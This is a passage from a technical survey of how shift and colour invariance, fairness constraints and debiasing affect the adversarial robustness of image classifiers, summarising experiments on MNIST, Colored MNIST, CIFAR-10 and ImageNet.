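3. Equal weights give every copy exactly the average score. Unequal weights of the same Euclidean length bring the averages closer together and scatter the copies around them, so equal weights give the widest Euclidean gap between the classes.

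Their example has one image in each class: a grey square with a white dot, and the same square with a black dot in the same place. On a scale from 0 to 1, grey is 0.5, white is 1 and black is 0. An unconstrained linear classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel, but a shift-invariant one has to add up all the pixels, only one of which is informative. The table gives the change that brings a 28 × 28 image to the decision boundary. Singla and colleagues use Euclidean distance, and the L-infinity column follows from the same weights.

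| Linear classifier | Euclidean change | L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the dot's pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds up all 784 pixels | 0.018 | 0.0006 |

The L-infinity change shrinks by a factor of 784, to about a sixth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

Singla and colleagues also prove that two infinitely wide networks learn these rules from the dot images. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, learns the first, and a convolutional network that averages its responses over the whole image learns the second. Real networks came close to the predicted distances.

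Most of this loss occurs because the network learns a linear rule, not because of shift invariance alone. A classifier could instead add the brightest and darkest pixel values and output "white dot" if the sum exceeds 1. This rule is shift-invariant and withstands any change below 0.25 per pixel. No shift-invariant rule can do better, because a white-dot image and a black-dot image with the dot somewhere else differ by at most 0.5 at any pixel. Shift invariance therefore halves the largest perturbation a classifier can withstand, from 0.5 to 0.25.

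### Shift invariance in trained networks

In their best-controlled experiment, Singla and colleagues trained MNIST networks that differed only in the amount of circular padding, which repeats the opposite edge of the image around its border. With no padding, the network is equivalent to a fully connected one, and more padding makes it more shift-invariant. The more invariant networks were less robust to both Euclidean and L-infinity PGD attacks.

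They found the same pattern when they compared standard network designs. The percentages below are consistency scores, which measure how often a network gives the same label after a shift.

| Dataset | Less invariant, more robust | More invariant, less robust |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No padding: 18.1% | Padding of 28 pixels: 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse fully connected network: 29.2%; AlexNet: 34.8% | ResNets: above 75% |
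| ImageNet | AlexNet: 78.1% | Other convolutional networks: above 85% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformers: 78.1% and 83.5% | Large ResNets: 87.2% and 88.3% |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons are weaker evidence because the designs differ in many other ways. On CIFAR-10, the two more robust networks were also less accurate on clean images. The attack was also fairly weak, with ten PGD steps and one random restart, so stronger attacks might change some of the gaps.

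Invariance can also increase adversarial robustness. Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets with 2,000 input values per example. In the first, each class contained random vectors at right angles to each other. In the second, the examples were waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example for the smallest version of each dataset.

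| Data | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random vector points it in a new direction, so the shifted copies soon spread through the whole space and leave less room between the classes, while a shifted wave is only a mixture of the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency, which are already in its class. In a third dataset, the gap between the classes predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did. The effect of colour invariance on robustness should therefore depend on whether recoloured copies of one class end up close to the other class.

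### Recent work on invariance and attacks

Invariance does protect a network against the specific change it covers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer that is almost unaffected by shifts, even half-pixel ones. When an attacker chose the worst shift of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps, or up to six in whole-pixel steps, the smaller ordinary model lost 25% of its accuracy and the larger lost 14%, while the alias-free versions lost 2% and less than 1%, respectively.

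*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) tests another alias-free transformer on shifts that also crop the image or blend neighbouring pixels. Strict invariance gave a clear advantage against circular shifts but a much smaller one against these more realistic shifts. Protection against recolouring may carry over just as poorly to arbitrary pixel changes.

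Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report a more favourable result for equivariant networks, whose internal features change predictably when the image is rotated or resized. Without adversarial training, their ten-layer rotation-equivariant network reached 52.37% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.03, compared with 54.0% for an adversarially trained ordinary network.

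This would be a striking exception, but the evaluation used only PGD and a one-step attack, so gradient masking could explain the result. The benefit also depended heavily on the network's design. Two other equivariant networks scored close to zero under PGD at larger budgets. On images with added blur, noise and other corruptions, a network with a rotation branch scored 13.59% under attack at a budget of 0.01, compared with 7.28% for an ordinary network. Adding a branch for changes of size reduced the score to 2.95%.

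The theory in the same paper concerns how the network's gradients behave along the rotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it places no such limit on perturbations in other directions, and almost all L-infinity perturbations are in other directions.

### When the true label changes but the output does not

A classifier can also be too insensitive. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as a changed image x′ that meets three conditions:

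- x′ is within the budget ε of a correctly classified image x.
- The classifier gives x and x′ the same label.
- People give x′ a different label from x, and it is still a recognisable member of some class.

An adversarial example that exploits excessive invariance changes an input's true label without changing the classifier's output, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate the difference with a classifier that always gives the same answer. This classifier is useless, but it is perfectly robust in the usual sense because no perturbation can change its output.

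A classifier that ignores part of the input can be vulnerable both to changes that preserve the true class and to changes that alter it. Jacobsen and colleagues consider two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere so that more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then places it on the inner sphere. The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still places it on the inner sphere.

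To find such examples on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched for its closest match among slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes. They then changed the test digit's pixels towards that match as far as the perturbation budget allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

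| L-infinity budget | Automated changes that succeeded | Hand-made changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the automated examples with a new label, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time at a budget of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. These percentages are rough because only about twenty images succeeded, but the direction is expected, since adversarial training at 0.3 trains a network to keep the same output for changes up to that size. Across a series of networks, training with a larger budget reduced agreement with people.

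One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation budget of 0.4, but its labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-made examples. The certificate's proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the true label.

Debiasing can create the same fault on purpose. If the task is to tell red signal lamps from green ones of the same shape, a colour-invariant classifier gives both the same label and gets one wrong. Changing red to green exceeds the usual L-infinity budgets, but a subtler colour change may fit within them. If a rash raises the red values in a photograph of skin by 0.1, a classifier that ignores colour will miss it, and this mistake will count as robustness at a budget of 0.1. A larger ε* is therefore an improvement only if perturbations of that size leave the true label unchanged.

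Ignoring colour can lower adversarial robustness even when colour really is spurious. Tramèr and colleagues describe a task in which a core feature is −0.5 or +0.5 and determines the true label. A spurious feature is −1 or +1 and nearly always matches the label in the training data, and many other features each give a little evidence. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature withstands a perturbation budget of 0.99 on examples where that feature matches the label, while one that uses only the core feature withstands just under 0.5. Switching from the spurious feature to the core feature therefore halves the budget the classifier withstands, ε*. The lower value is the right one, because a change of more than 0.5 to the core feature can alter the true label.

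The ordinary classifier in this task also relies on the many weak features, which again makes it easy to attack. Randomising every feature except the core one during training would remove this vulnerability, but randomising only the large spurious feature would not.

### Equal error rates and the decision boundary

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, study a constraint that requires similar error rates for every group. An earlier version from 2022 was titled *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Their main method adds a penalty to the training loss for each gap between a group's average loss and the overall average.

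They prove the effect for two classes on a line, where each class is also a group. One class has a narrow bell-shaped distribution and the other a wide one, and the classifier is a single threshold between them. The most accurate threshold makes more mistakes on the wide group. Equalising the error rates requires moving the threshold towards the narrow group, where many examples lie close together.

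To see the size of the effect, suppose the groups are equally large, with means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2.

| | Most accurate threshold | Fair threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| Error, narrow group | 10.8% | 25.2% |
| Error, wide group | 35.2% | 25.2% |
| Overall error | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| Overall error under attack, ε = 0.25 | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| Average distance to the threshold | 1.53 | 1.45 |

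With equal groups and equal error rates, half of the examples must fall on each side of the threshold. The fair threshold is therefore the median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. A threshold chosen for robustness moves the other way, towards the wide group.

The experiments used face photographs labelled by ethnicity or age, as well as Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the ethnicity task, Tran and colleagues found that boundary error, the share of images that a network classifies correctly until an attack within the budget changes its answer, was up to 9% larger for the fair networks. They report similar results for methods that minimise the worst group's loss, as Group DRO does.

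Two of the measurements are indirect. The attack took one random step and one gradient step, so it may have missed many adversarial examples. Tran and colleagues estimated distance from the boundary using the gap between the two highest class probabilities. This gap also depends on the scale of the logits, so a fair network could score lower only because it is less confident.

How much fairness lowers robustness also depends on the training loss. Ordinary losses keep growing as a mistake gets worse, so a few badly misclassified examples can move the decision boundary a long way. When Tran and colleagues capped the loss on each example, the fair networks had lower error on clean images and lower boundary error. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) qualify the result further in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*. They study attacks on both fairness and accuracy, and find that robustness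 to one kind of attack can improve robustness to the other. Their combined adversarial training improved both.

Colour debiasing differs from the problem in the theorem, where the classifier can equalise errors only by favouring one class over the other. In Colored MNIST, each class contains both red and green digits, so a classifier can equalise errors by giving colour less weight, without favouring either class. This can help every group, as in the earlier weighted-average example, where removing a faint tint raised ε* on both aligned and conflicting images.

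### What colour invariance removes

Singla and colleagues prove their theorem for linear classifiers and shifts, and Tran and colleagues prove theirs for a single threshold between two bell curves. Both theorems apply only by analogy to a deep network that ignores colour. The trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe applies to any classifier, but only when the allowed perturbations are large enough to change the true label.

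Requiring a linear classifier to ignore colour removes far less information than requiring it to ignore shifts. If a 28 × 28 image has a red and a green value at each pixel, and the score must stay the same when the two colours are swapped everywhere, then the weights on red and green must be equal at each pixel. The classifier can therefore use only the sum of red and green at each pixel, but these 784 brightness values still contain the digit's entire shape. If the score must instead stay the same when the image is shifted, the classifier can use only two numbers, the total red and the total green.

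Adding a green copy of every red 3 also cannot bring the 3s closer to the 8s in L-infinity distance than they would be if all the digits were one colour. At their most different pixel, a red digit and a green digit differ by at least as much as the same two digits in matching colours. The best possible shape-based classifier therefore loses no robustness when it has to handle both colours.

Invariance can still make a particular network less robust. If the network adds the red and green values, an attacker can brighten a black background pixel in both channels, changing the sum by 2ε. Fooling this network may take only half the perturbation needed to fool one that uses the larger of the two values, although both ignore colour equally well.

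Ignoring a feature lowers robustness most when that feature was the only one that was hard to change. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) analyses images with one strong feature and many weak ones, in which an attacker can either add L-infinity noise or move the strong feature to one of several positions (49 if it can shift by up to three pixels in each direction). A classifier can resist the movement by ignoring the strong feature in every position, but it then depends on weak features that small pixel changes can reverse. If it relies on the strong feature instead, it can resist the noise, but the attacker can hide that feature by moving it. The paper proves that robustness to both attacks is nearly impossible in this task. Debiasing poses the same problem when a bold colour is the only strong signal in the image. In Colored MNIST, the digit's strokes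 are also a strong signal if the network learns to use them.

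## Attacks on colour-reliant and debiased classifiers

Experiments on trained networks provide little evidence that ignoring colour makes a classifier harder to attack. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, networks that recognised coloured digits by shape lost nearly all their accuracy, while networks that relied on colour kept nearly all their correct answers. However, when colour pointed to the wrong label, the colour-reliant networks had few correct answers even before the attack. Three studies address closely related questions, but none measures the smallest perturbation that forces a chosen label at a set confidence.

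### Domain-generalisation methods on Colored MNIST

Domain generalisation means training on several environments to do well in a new one. Zou and Liu, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, tested whether methods for this also withstand attacks. Their Colored MNIST has the usual two classes and flipped labels, with three environments in which colour matches the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of images. They tested on each environment in turn, after training on the other two.

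For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random settings of a small convolutional network and kept the network that did best on held-out images from the training environments. They attacked it with untargeted 20-step PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. With two classes, this is equivalent to a targeted attack with a target confidence of one half.

The table covers ordinary training, V-REx, CDANN and four other methods. Representation self-challenging (RSC) repeatedly switches off the features that respond most strongly, so the network has to learn others. MAT trains on adversarial perturbations that many images share. AT is adversarial training on all training environments together, and RDANN adds a term that aligns those environments. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

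| Method | Tested where colour matches 90% | Tested where colour matches 80% | Tested where colour matches 10% | Average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.7% → 2.2% | 72.8% → 5.5% | 9.8% → 9.8% | 5.8% |
| V-REx | 72.9% → 3.7% | 73.9% → 5.9% | 10.3% → 9.8% | 6.4% |
| CDANN | 71.4% → 11.7% | 72.5% → 4.6% | 10.0% → 8.1% | 8.2% |
| RSC | 72.7% → 1.2% | 72.9% → 3.7% | 10.2% → 6.7% | 3.9% |
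| MAT | 72.7% → 21.2% | 73.9% → 1.6% | 9.9% → 9.3% | 10.7% |
| AT | 73.7% → 72.3% | 73.7% → 72.5% | 10.2% → 10.2% | 51.6% |
| RDANN | 73.3% → 72.0% | 73.2% → 71.7% | 9.7% → 9.7% | 51.1% |

Judged by the averages in the last column, V-REx and CDANN are hardly more robust than ordinary training, and adversarial training is far more robust than all three. The gap between ordinary and adversarial training is real, but the small differences among the other three methods are much harder to interpret because the averages combine two kinds of failure.

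### Errors before the attack and errors it caused

An image counts against adversarial accuracy whether the network misclassified it before the attack or only under attack. The results by environment separate these two cases, and for ordinary training they divide the test images as follows.

| Test environment | Wrong before the attack | Made wrong by the attack | Still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches 90% | 28.3% | 69.5% | 2.2% |
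| Colour matches 80% | 27.2% | 67.3% | 5.5% |
| Colour matches 10% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

Flipped labels alone account for about 25 points of error. The attack caused nearly all of the avoidable error in the first two rows and none in the last. More than half of ordinary training's 5.8% average comes from the environment where the network was least accurate before the attack.

The difference comes from how well colour predicted the label during training. When the 80% environment was used for testing, the network trained on the 90% and 10% environments, so colour matched the label on exactly half of the training images and was useless for prediction. When the 90% environment was used for testing, colour matched the label on 45% of the training images and was nearly useless. In both cases, ordinary training produced networks that relied on shape, with accuracy close to the 75% ceiling for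 shape alone. When the 10% environment was used for testing, colour matched the label on 85% of the training images, and the network scored about the same as a colour-only rule would.

Zou and Liu offer a similar explanation for the accuracies without an attack. They borrow a theorem that bounds, for linear classifiers, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the core features by a quantity proportional to ln(q/(1−q)) / ln(T+1). Here q is the share of training images on which the spurious feature points the more common way, and T is training time. The numerator is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.20 for 55% and 1.73 for 85%, so the bound allows almost nine times as much reliance at 85% as at 55%. The theorem assumes that the core features separate the classes perfectly, which the flipped labels prevent, so it illustrates the explanation but does not prove it for this dataset.

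The comparison between methods therefore never tests a biased network against a debiased one. In the first two test environments, ordinary training had little reason to rely on colour, so V-REx and CDANN had almost nothing to remove. In the reversed environment, there was a strong bias to remove, but both methods failed, scoring 10.3% and 10.0% before any attack. Choosing the settings by accuracy on the training environments rewards the use of colour, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found. The difference between 5.8% and 6.4% therefore doesn't show how successful debiasing affects robustness to attack.

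### Shape-based and colour-based networks compared

Comparing the same results across environments is more informative, because it contrasts networks that relied on shape with networks that relied on colour. The next table gives the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct after the attack.

| Method | Colour matches 90% (shape-based) | Colour matches 80% (shape-based) | Colour matches 10% (colour-based) |
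|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3% | 8% | 100% |
| V-REx | 5% | 8% | 95% |
| CDANN | 16% | 6% | 81% |
| RSC | 2% | 5% | 66% |

In the reversed environment, almost all the images that a colour-based network classifies correctly are aligned. The colour is also bold, so under the scale condition from the linear models it should protect aligned images, and it did.

Relying on colour does not guarantee this protection. Suppose a network sums red minus green over the whole image. The average pixel value in MNIST is about 0.13, so a typical red digit scores about 102 over its 784 pixels. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can add 0.1 of green everywhere and remove 0.1 of red from the strokes, which cover about a fifth of the image. This lowers the score by about 93, so a typical digit barely keeps its label and a thin one loses it. The network that lost no correct answers probably responded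 more strongly to bright colour than to faint colour. RSC's network, which lost a third of its correct answers, may have done this to a lesser extent.

If a debiasing method produced a network like the shape-based ones, its accuracy in the reversed environment would be about 72% before an attack, compared with 10% for the colour-based network. At a budget of 0.1, its accuracy would fall to roughly 2% to 6%, below the colour-based network's 9.8%. The debiased network would be ahead at very small budgets and behind at 0.1, so a study that tested only one budget could reach either conclusion. On data where 85% of images are aligned, the colour-based network might keep around 85% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, if it resisted the attack equally well there.

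These inferences are weakened by the fact that the shape-based and colour-based networks trained on different data and faced different test images. Each cell also comes from only one selected network, and MAT's results of 21.2% and 1.6% in two similar situations suggest that chance has a large effect. Finally, the successful attacks show that the shape-based networks are fragile, but a better attack might have broken the colour-based ones too.

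### Attack strength and the missing AutoAttack result

The choice of attack mattered a great deal for the networks that had not trained on attacked images. Zou and Liu also used a one-step gradient attack at the same budget. Among the seven methods other than AT and RDANN, RSC had the highest average adversarial accuracy under the one-step attack, at 27.3%, but the lowest under 20-step PGD, at 3.9%.

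The Colored MNIST results in *OOD-Adv* do not include AutoAttack, which would have been a sensible check on the remaining differences. The commands that Zou and Liu published with their code also run AutoAttack only on the other four datasets. They do not explain the omission in either place. The likely reason is that one of AutoAttack's losses needs more than two classes and Colored MNIST has only two, although they could still have run AutoAttack without that loss.

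Results on the other datasets show which PGD figures are reliable. In one environment of VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, CDANN's accuracy was 12.1% under PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack. PGD could therefore also overestimate the accuracy of CDANN (11.7%) and MAT (21.2%) on Colored MNIST. The average adversarial accuracy of AT and RDANN, however, was at most 1.2 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD on any of the four datasets, so their large advantage on Colored MNIST is unlikely to come from a weak attack.

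### Adversarial training with and without alignment

Zou and Liu propose two methods, AT and RDANN. AT minimises the average loss on attacked images over all training environments, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. During training, it computes the perturbations with ten PGD steps at the same budget as in the test.

RDANN adds a term based on a bound on adversarial error in an unseen environment. Leaving out the terms that depend on the amount of data and the capacity of the network, the bound has three parts:

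- the average adversarial error in the training environments
- how much adversarial error can differ between the training environments
- the distance from the test environment to the nearest mixture of training environments

AT works on the first part and RDANN on the first two. RDANN splits the network into a feature extractor and a classifier. A second classifier, using the same features, searches for the largest difference in adversarial loss between pairs of training environments, and the feature extractor learns to reduce that difference. This resembles the domain-adversarial training described earlier, except that the second classifier compares losses on attacked images instead of predicting which environment an image came from.

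On Colored MNIST, the network trained with AT kept about 98% of its correct answers under attack in the environments where it relied on shape. Its average accuracy fell only from 52.5% to 51.6%. It had already made most of its errors before the attack, mainly in the reversed environment, where it got only 10.2% right. AT therefore made the network robust but did not stop it from relying on colour.

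Alignment did not help. RDANN averaged 51.1%, half a point below AT, and scored 9.7% in the reversed environment. The third part of the bound helps to explain why. Every Colored MNIST environment mixes images whose colour matches the label with images whose colour does not, so the 80% environment is exactly seven parts of the 90% environment to one part of the 10% environment. The 90% environment lies just outside the range from 10% to 80%, but the 10% environment lies far outside the range from 80% to 90%, and no training method can change that distance.

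The two training environments in that last case also differ too little to strongly discourage the classifier from using colour. A colour-only rule is wrong on 10% of images in one and 20% in the other, and this ten-point gap is the only difference the alignment term can use. In the test environment, the same rule is wrong on 90% of images.

Zou and Liu report that accuracy falls as the test environment moves further from the training ones, with or without adversarial training. Their figures support this for accuracy before an attack, and for AT and RDANN under attack, but not for ordinary training under attack. There, adversarial accuracy was 5.5% in the closest environment, 2.2% in the next and 9.8% in the most distant, so a network can be most robust at this budget in the environment where its reliance on colour does the most harm.

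On photographs, RDANN and AT gave similar results on average, but greater robustness came with lower ordinary accuracy. With a budget of 4/255 on VLCS, AT raised adversarial accuracy from 0.0% to 42.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.2% to 56.0%. Under attack, RDANN was 2.3 points more accurate than AT on VLCS and 1.6 points less accurate on OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects. Over all five datasets, the two methods averaged 53.3% and 53.2%.

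### Random recolouring on plain digits

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) attacked networks after RandConv, a debiasing method that uses random filters, had clearly worked. They trained the networks on 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and SYN (computer-generated digits).

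They compared RandConv with ordinary training and two other approaches, M-ADA and AFLite. M-ADA adds training images perturbed to raise the network's loss. AFLite removes images that simple classifiers label easily, on the theory that those images are the most likely to contain shortcuts. It kept only a tenth of the training set.

| Training | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYN | Average of the three unseen sets |
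|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 58.1% | 33.9% | 45.9% | 46.0% |
| RandConv | 98.9% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| M-ADA | 99.3% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| AFLite | 95.3% | 51.0% | 22.1% | 27.8% | 33.7% |

RandConv raised average accuracy on the unseen sets by almost 23 points. Its largest gain was on MNIST-M, whose backgrounds have the kind of colour and texture that RandConv randomises.

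The team then ran ten attacks on MNIST images, using Euclidean and L-infinity versions of five methods: a one-step gradient attack, PGD, the closely related basic iterative method, DeepFool and random uniform noise. They plotted accuracy at 20 budgets between 0 and 2 and summarised each curve by the area under it.

In the image classification results, they report that debiasing was more robust than ordinary training. In their later summary of all the experiments, they credit debiasing with greater robustness only on the two language tasks and leave out the image task. These statements cannot both be right, so it would be unsafe to use the experiment to support either answer.

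The experiment tests whether extra invariance to colour and texture adds robustness. The training digits were greyscale, so the ordinary network had no colour shortcut to lose, and even a clear gain would be weak evidence that removing a colour bias makes a network more robust.

The range of budgets is also a problem for the L-infinity attacks. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and at 1, into any other image. If the 20 budgets are evenly spaced, only about five are below 0.5. Any above-chance accuracy at the larger budgets shows that the attack is weak, and a weak attack such as random noise can add a lot to the area under the curve.

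Gokhale and colleagues report consistent results for the other two approaches, M-ADA and AFLite. M-ADA was the most robust on digits, as expected of a method that trains on harmful perturbations. AFLite was less robust than ordinary training under all ten attacks. This suggests that trying to remove shortcuts can backfire, although the loss of 90% of the training data may explain much of the result. When ordinary training used equally small random samples, it still did better than AFLite on unseen digits.

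They also report that accuracy on unseen digits and robustness rise together. They found this by training networks on 10% to 100% of the data, and more data could improve both without either causing the other. The correlation is therefore no reason to expect RandConv's 23-point gain to carry over to robustness against attacks.

Debiasing helped slightly on the language tasks, where the two accounts agree. Accuracy on altered sentences rose from 79.7% to 80.1% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 59.5% to 60.6% for question answering. Those experiments used other debiasing methods and changed words or characters, so they are weak evidence about L-infinity attacks on images.

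### A tint that improved robustness

Moayeri and colleagues took the opposite approach and added a colour cue to see what it did to robustness. They used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes of photographs have no deliberate link to colour, and proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the ten classes into two groups of five.
2. Tint most images in one group red and most in the other green, by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel and clipping the result at 1. Give the remaining images the opposite tint.
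3. Train a standard network from scratch, in the ordinary way, to recognise all ten classes.
4. Attack it on test images with the same mixture of tints as the training images.

They repeated this with different ratios of usual to opposite tints. The tint carried no information at 1:1 and matched the class group on 95% of images at 19:1.

A stronger correlation made the networks more accurate both before and under attack. The gain was larger under attack, where the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large as on clean images. So the tint made the task easier and also gave the networks evidence that the attacker had trouble removing.

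The size of the tint fits this explanation. A red-tinted image and its green-tinted copy differ by 0.25 in both the red and green channels. To make the tint neutral, an attacker has to move each of those values halfway, by 0.125, or about 32/255. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with changes of about 0.009 on average, less than a tenth as large. The written description of the tint experiment doesn't specify the attack's norm or budgets, so the comparison with 0.125 applies only if the attack used the L-infinity norm.

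The choice of class groups probably made the tint especially useful. In the standard order of CIFAR-10, the first five classes are aeroplane, car, bird, cat and deer, and the last five are dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The tint therefore helped to separate cats from dogs, cars from trucks and deer from horses, pairs that a network might otherwise easily confuse. An untargeted attacker usually aims for the easiest wrong label, and the tint made several of these labels harder to reach.

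A targeted attack could give a different result. Cats and deer usually have the same tint, so the tint offers no direct protection when the attacker wants a cat classified as a deer. If the attacker wants the cat classified as a dog, the tint is evidence against the target. The effect of colour on ε* should therefore depend on the target label, which an untargeted test cannot show.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with two other cues, brightness and background. For brightness, they multiplied pixel values by 1.25 in images from one class group and by 0.75 in images from the other. For background, they used photographs with replaced backgrounds from ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. They fine-tuned adversarially trained networks on images whose new background came from either the same class or a random class, then attacked each network on the kind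 of images it had trained on. Same-class backgrounds increased accuracy for every network, and in nearly all cases the increase was larger under attack.

### Why conflicting images can still gain

None of this rules out a benefit from debiasing on conflicting images. At a ratio of 19:1, only one test image in 20 had the opposite tint, so the overall accuracy says almost nothing about such images. Invented numbers show how much an average can hide. Suppose a tint-reliant network and a network that ignores the tint have these accuracies under the same attack:

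| Test images | Tint-reliant network | Network that ignores the tint |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 40% | 30% |
| Conflicting | 5% | 30% |
| Mixture, 95% aligned | 38% | 30% |
| Mixture, 50% aligned | 23% | 30% |

The tint-reliant network scores eight points higher on the mixture that matches its training data but 25 points lower on conflicting images. At these margins, it falls behind once fewer than about 71% of the test images are aligned. The experiment kept the tint informative at test time, so it measured the case where relying on colour helps most.

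The linear models predict the same split when colour is the stronger signal. Zou and Liu's results are compatible with that prediction, since their colour-based networks misclassified almost all conflicting images before the attack and withstood it on most aligned ones.

The tint experiment also confounds the effect of the network with that of the test set, because each network was tested on images with its own training ratio. A network trained at 1:1 should do about equally well on any mixture if it ignores the tint, but the published comparison relies on this assumption without a test of it. No debiasing method was applied to a network trained at 19:1, so the experiment does not show what happens when a network stops using a cue it has already learned.

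### What the experiments imply about ε*

A narrow literature search found no study that compares colour-biased and colour-debiased classifiers by the smallest L-infinity perturbation that produces a chosen label at a set confidence. The search could have missed one.

Zou and Liu's results put rough limits on ε* at a confidence of one half. The ordinarily trained networks that relied on shape had adversarial accuracies of 2.2% and 5.5% at a budget of 0.1, so ε* was at most 0.1 on about 95% of test images. For the colour-based network, ε* was zero on the roughly 90% of reversed images that it misclassified before any attack, and apparently above 0.1 on the rest.

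Successful debiasing on this dataset would then raise ε* from zero on most conflicting images, because the network would now classify them correctly, but ε* would usually stay below 0.1. On most aligned images, ε* would fall from above 0.1 to below it. Debiasing would correct many errors, but an attacker could bring most of them back with a perturbation that leaves the digit easy to read.

Higher confidence thresholds could change the comparison, because the flipped labels limit how confident a well-calibrated shape-based network can be. A debiased network could look better at a threshold of 90% than at 50%, but none of the three studies recorded the confidence its attacks reached.

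The experiments also did not test faint colours, where debiasing should in theory help most. The digits had fully saturated colours, and the CIFAR-10 tint was over ten times as large as the changes that usually fool an ordinary network.

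## What adversarial training does to shortcuts, and what debiasing adds to it

Adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to fool, but it does not reliably stop the classifier from using shortcuts. Networks trained against L2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean size of a perturbation, usually rely on image backgrounds more than ordinary networks do. We would expect the opposite if shortcuts were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Results for L-infinity training are mixed. Some newer methods combine adversarial training with debiasing. One of them raised adversarial accuracy by about a percentage point, but its tests do not show that it removed a shortcut.

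### Backgrounds in twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks that another team had published, ten ResNet-18s and ten larger ResNet-50s. For each size, five networks were trained against L2 attacks with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and five against L-infinity attacks with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The baseline for each size was an ordinarily trained network.

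One test used the two ImageNet-9 sets described earlier, in which each object is pasted onto a background from either its own class or a random class. The background gap is a network's accuracy on the same-class set minus its accuracy on the random-class set. Both sets have pasted backgrounds, so the gap mostly reflects the effect of matching the background to the object.

Another test used the Waterbirds photographs described earlier. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, trained a new last layer to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatching images.

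They also measured the effect of adding noise to only part of an image. If noise on the object hurts a network much more than noise on the background, the network relies mainly on the object. They ran this test on ten broad classes in the RIVAL10 dataset and on all 1,000 ImageNet classes in Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core region of each image.

| Test | L2 training | L-infinity training |
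|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 background gap | Larger than the baseline in 9 of 10 networks | Larger in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds gap | Larger in 10 of 10 | Larger in 6 of 10 |
| Relative reliance on the object, RIVAL10 | Fell | Fell |
| Relative reliance on the core region, Salient ImageNet-1M | Fell | No consistent fall |

The L2 results are consistent, and the background gaps mostly grew with the training budget. The L-infinity results are much weaker, because five or six networks out of ten is about what we would expect if L-infinity training had no effect on background reliance. The ten comparisons are also not independent. Five networks share each baseline, so one unusual baseline could shift five results.

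Results on a wider version of ResNet-50 were similar. L2 training at a budget of 5 produced a background gap 50% larger than the baseline's, while some networks trained with L-infinity perturbations had smaller gaps than their baseline. The mixed results for L-infinity training are consistent with the linear models of Moayeri and colleagues and of *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, in which the outcome depends on the scale or separability of the features.

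### Allowing for lower accuracy

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on clean images, which complicates these comparisons. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 75.8% on ImageNet, compared with 56.1% after L2 training at a budget of 5 and 54.5% after L-infinity training at 8/255. A less accurate network has less accuracy to lose when the background changes, so the absolute gap can understate its reliance on backgrounds. As a share of accuracy on same-class backgrounds, the gap was 18.9% for the L2 network, almost twice the ordinary network's 9.7%.

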